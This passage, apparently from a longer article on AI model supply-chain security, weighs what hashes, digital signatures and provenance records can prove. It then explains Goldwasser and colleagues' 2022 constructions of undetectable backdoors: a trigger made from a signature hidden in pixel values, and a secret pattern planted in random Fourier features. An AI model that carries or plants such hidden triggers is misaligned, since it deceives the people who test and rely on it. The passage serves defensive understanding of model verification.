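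Without GPT-3's weights, customers couldn't scan the model for a backdoor or remove one. They could only limit the damage, for example by having a person review any code it wrote. Their test results would also stop applying whenever OpenAI changed the hosted model.

### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

People who download a model can at least compare its hash with the one the developer published. OpenAI's public code for CLIP does this automatically when it downloads a checkpoint.

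A hash is only as reliable as the place where the user found it. Someone who uploads an altered CLIP can publish the altered file's hash next to it, and the two will match. A digital signature helps with this. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file, but the user still has to know whose key it is. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their files too, and the signature would have been valid for the account "Open-OSS".

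Recording a checkpoint's hash also lets users check that a later download is the same file they tested. If a company had tested one of the Mir2k models and downloaded it again after the chat template changed, the hashes would not have matched.

Hashes can also help with quantized copies, even though a copy's hash never matches the original's. If the volunteer who made the copy names the program and settings, another person can often repeat the conversion on the developer's file and check that the result has the same hash as the volunteer's copy. One trustworthy person could do this for everyone who downloads the copy.

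None of these checks shows that the original was clean. A provenance record goes further by listing the data, code and earlier checkpoints that went into a model. A user could use it to find out that the model descends from a checkpoint now known to be compromised, or that its developer used a dataset whose images had changed.

But a signed provenance record can still omit poisoned examples, because the developer may be dishonest or may not know about them. To verify the record, someone would need the data and enough money to repeat the training, about $74,000 for CLIP's largest Vision Transformer at the price given earlier. Large training runs on GPUs usually differ slightly each time, so the result would probably not match bit for bit even if the record were accurate.

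### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners might eventually solve some of these problems, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect.

Their first construction works for any classifier $f$ and uses a digital signature as the trigger. The attacker publishes

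$$f'(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker can hide the signature in tiny changes to the input, such as the last digits of a picture's pixel values. A tester who can only query the model would have to find an input on which $f'$ and $f$ disagree, which amounts to forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no tester can do that in a reasonable time. Each signature also fits only one input, so someone who intercepts a picture with the trigger can't reuse the trigger on another picture.

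This applies to GPT-3's customers. It doesn't show that GPT-3 had a backdoor, but no amount of ordinary querying could have ruled one out. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, so the first construction doesn't guarantee that the backdoor would stay hidden from them.

With the second construction, even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, but this works only for simpler models. One such model, called random Fourier features, has a layer of random numbers, and the trainer trains only the step after it. The attacker draws the "random" numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

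Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this for networks like CLIP or GPT-3, whose training changes every layer. Unlike the backdoors in their proofs, those in the CLIP experiments come from ordinary training on a fixed trigger and leave traces that scanners often find, such as embeddings that cluster together. The result rules out a test that can verify that any clean model is clean, but a test that catches most real attacks may still be possible.

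The proofs also concern detection before anyone uses the trigger, so a defence that alters each input might still stop an undetected backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues consider adding random noise to the input several times, which would usually destroy a hidden signature, and averaging the model's answers. They show that this can work if the right answer doesn't change much when the input changes slightly. That assumption is reasonable for a photograph of a dog but harder to apply to text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.
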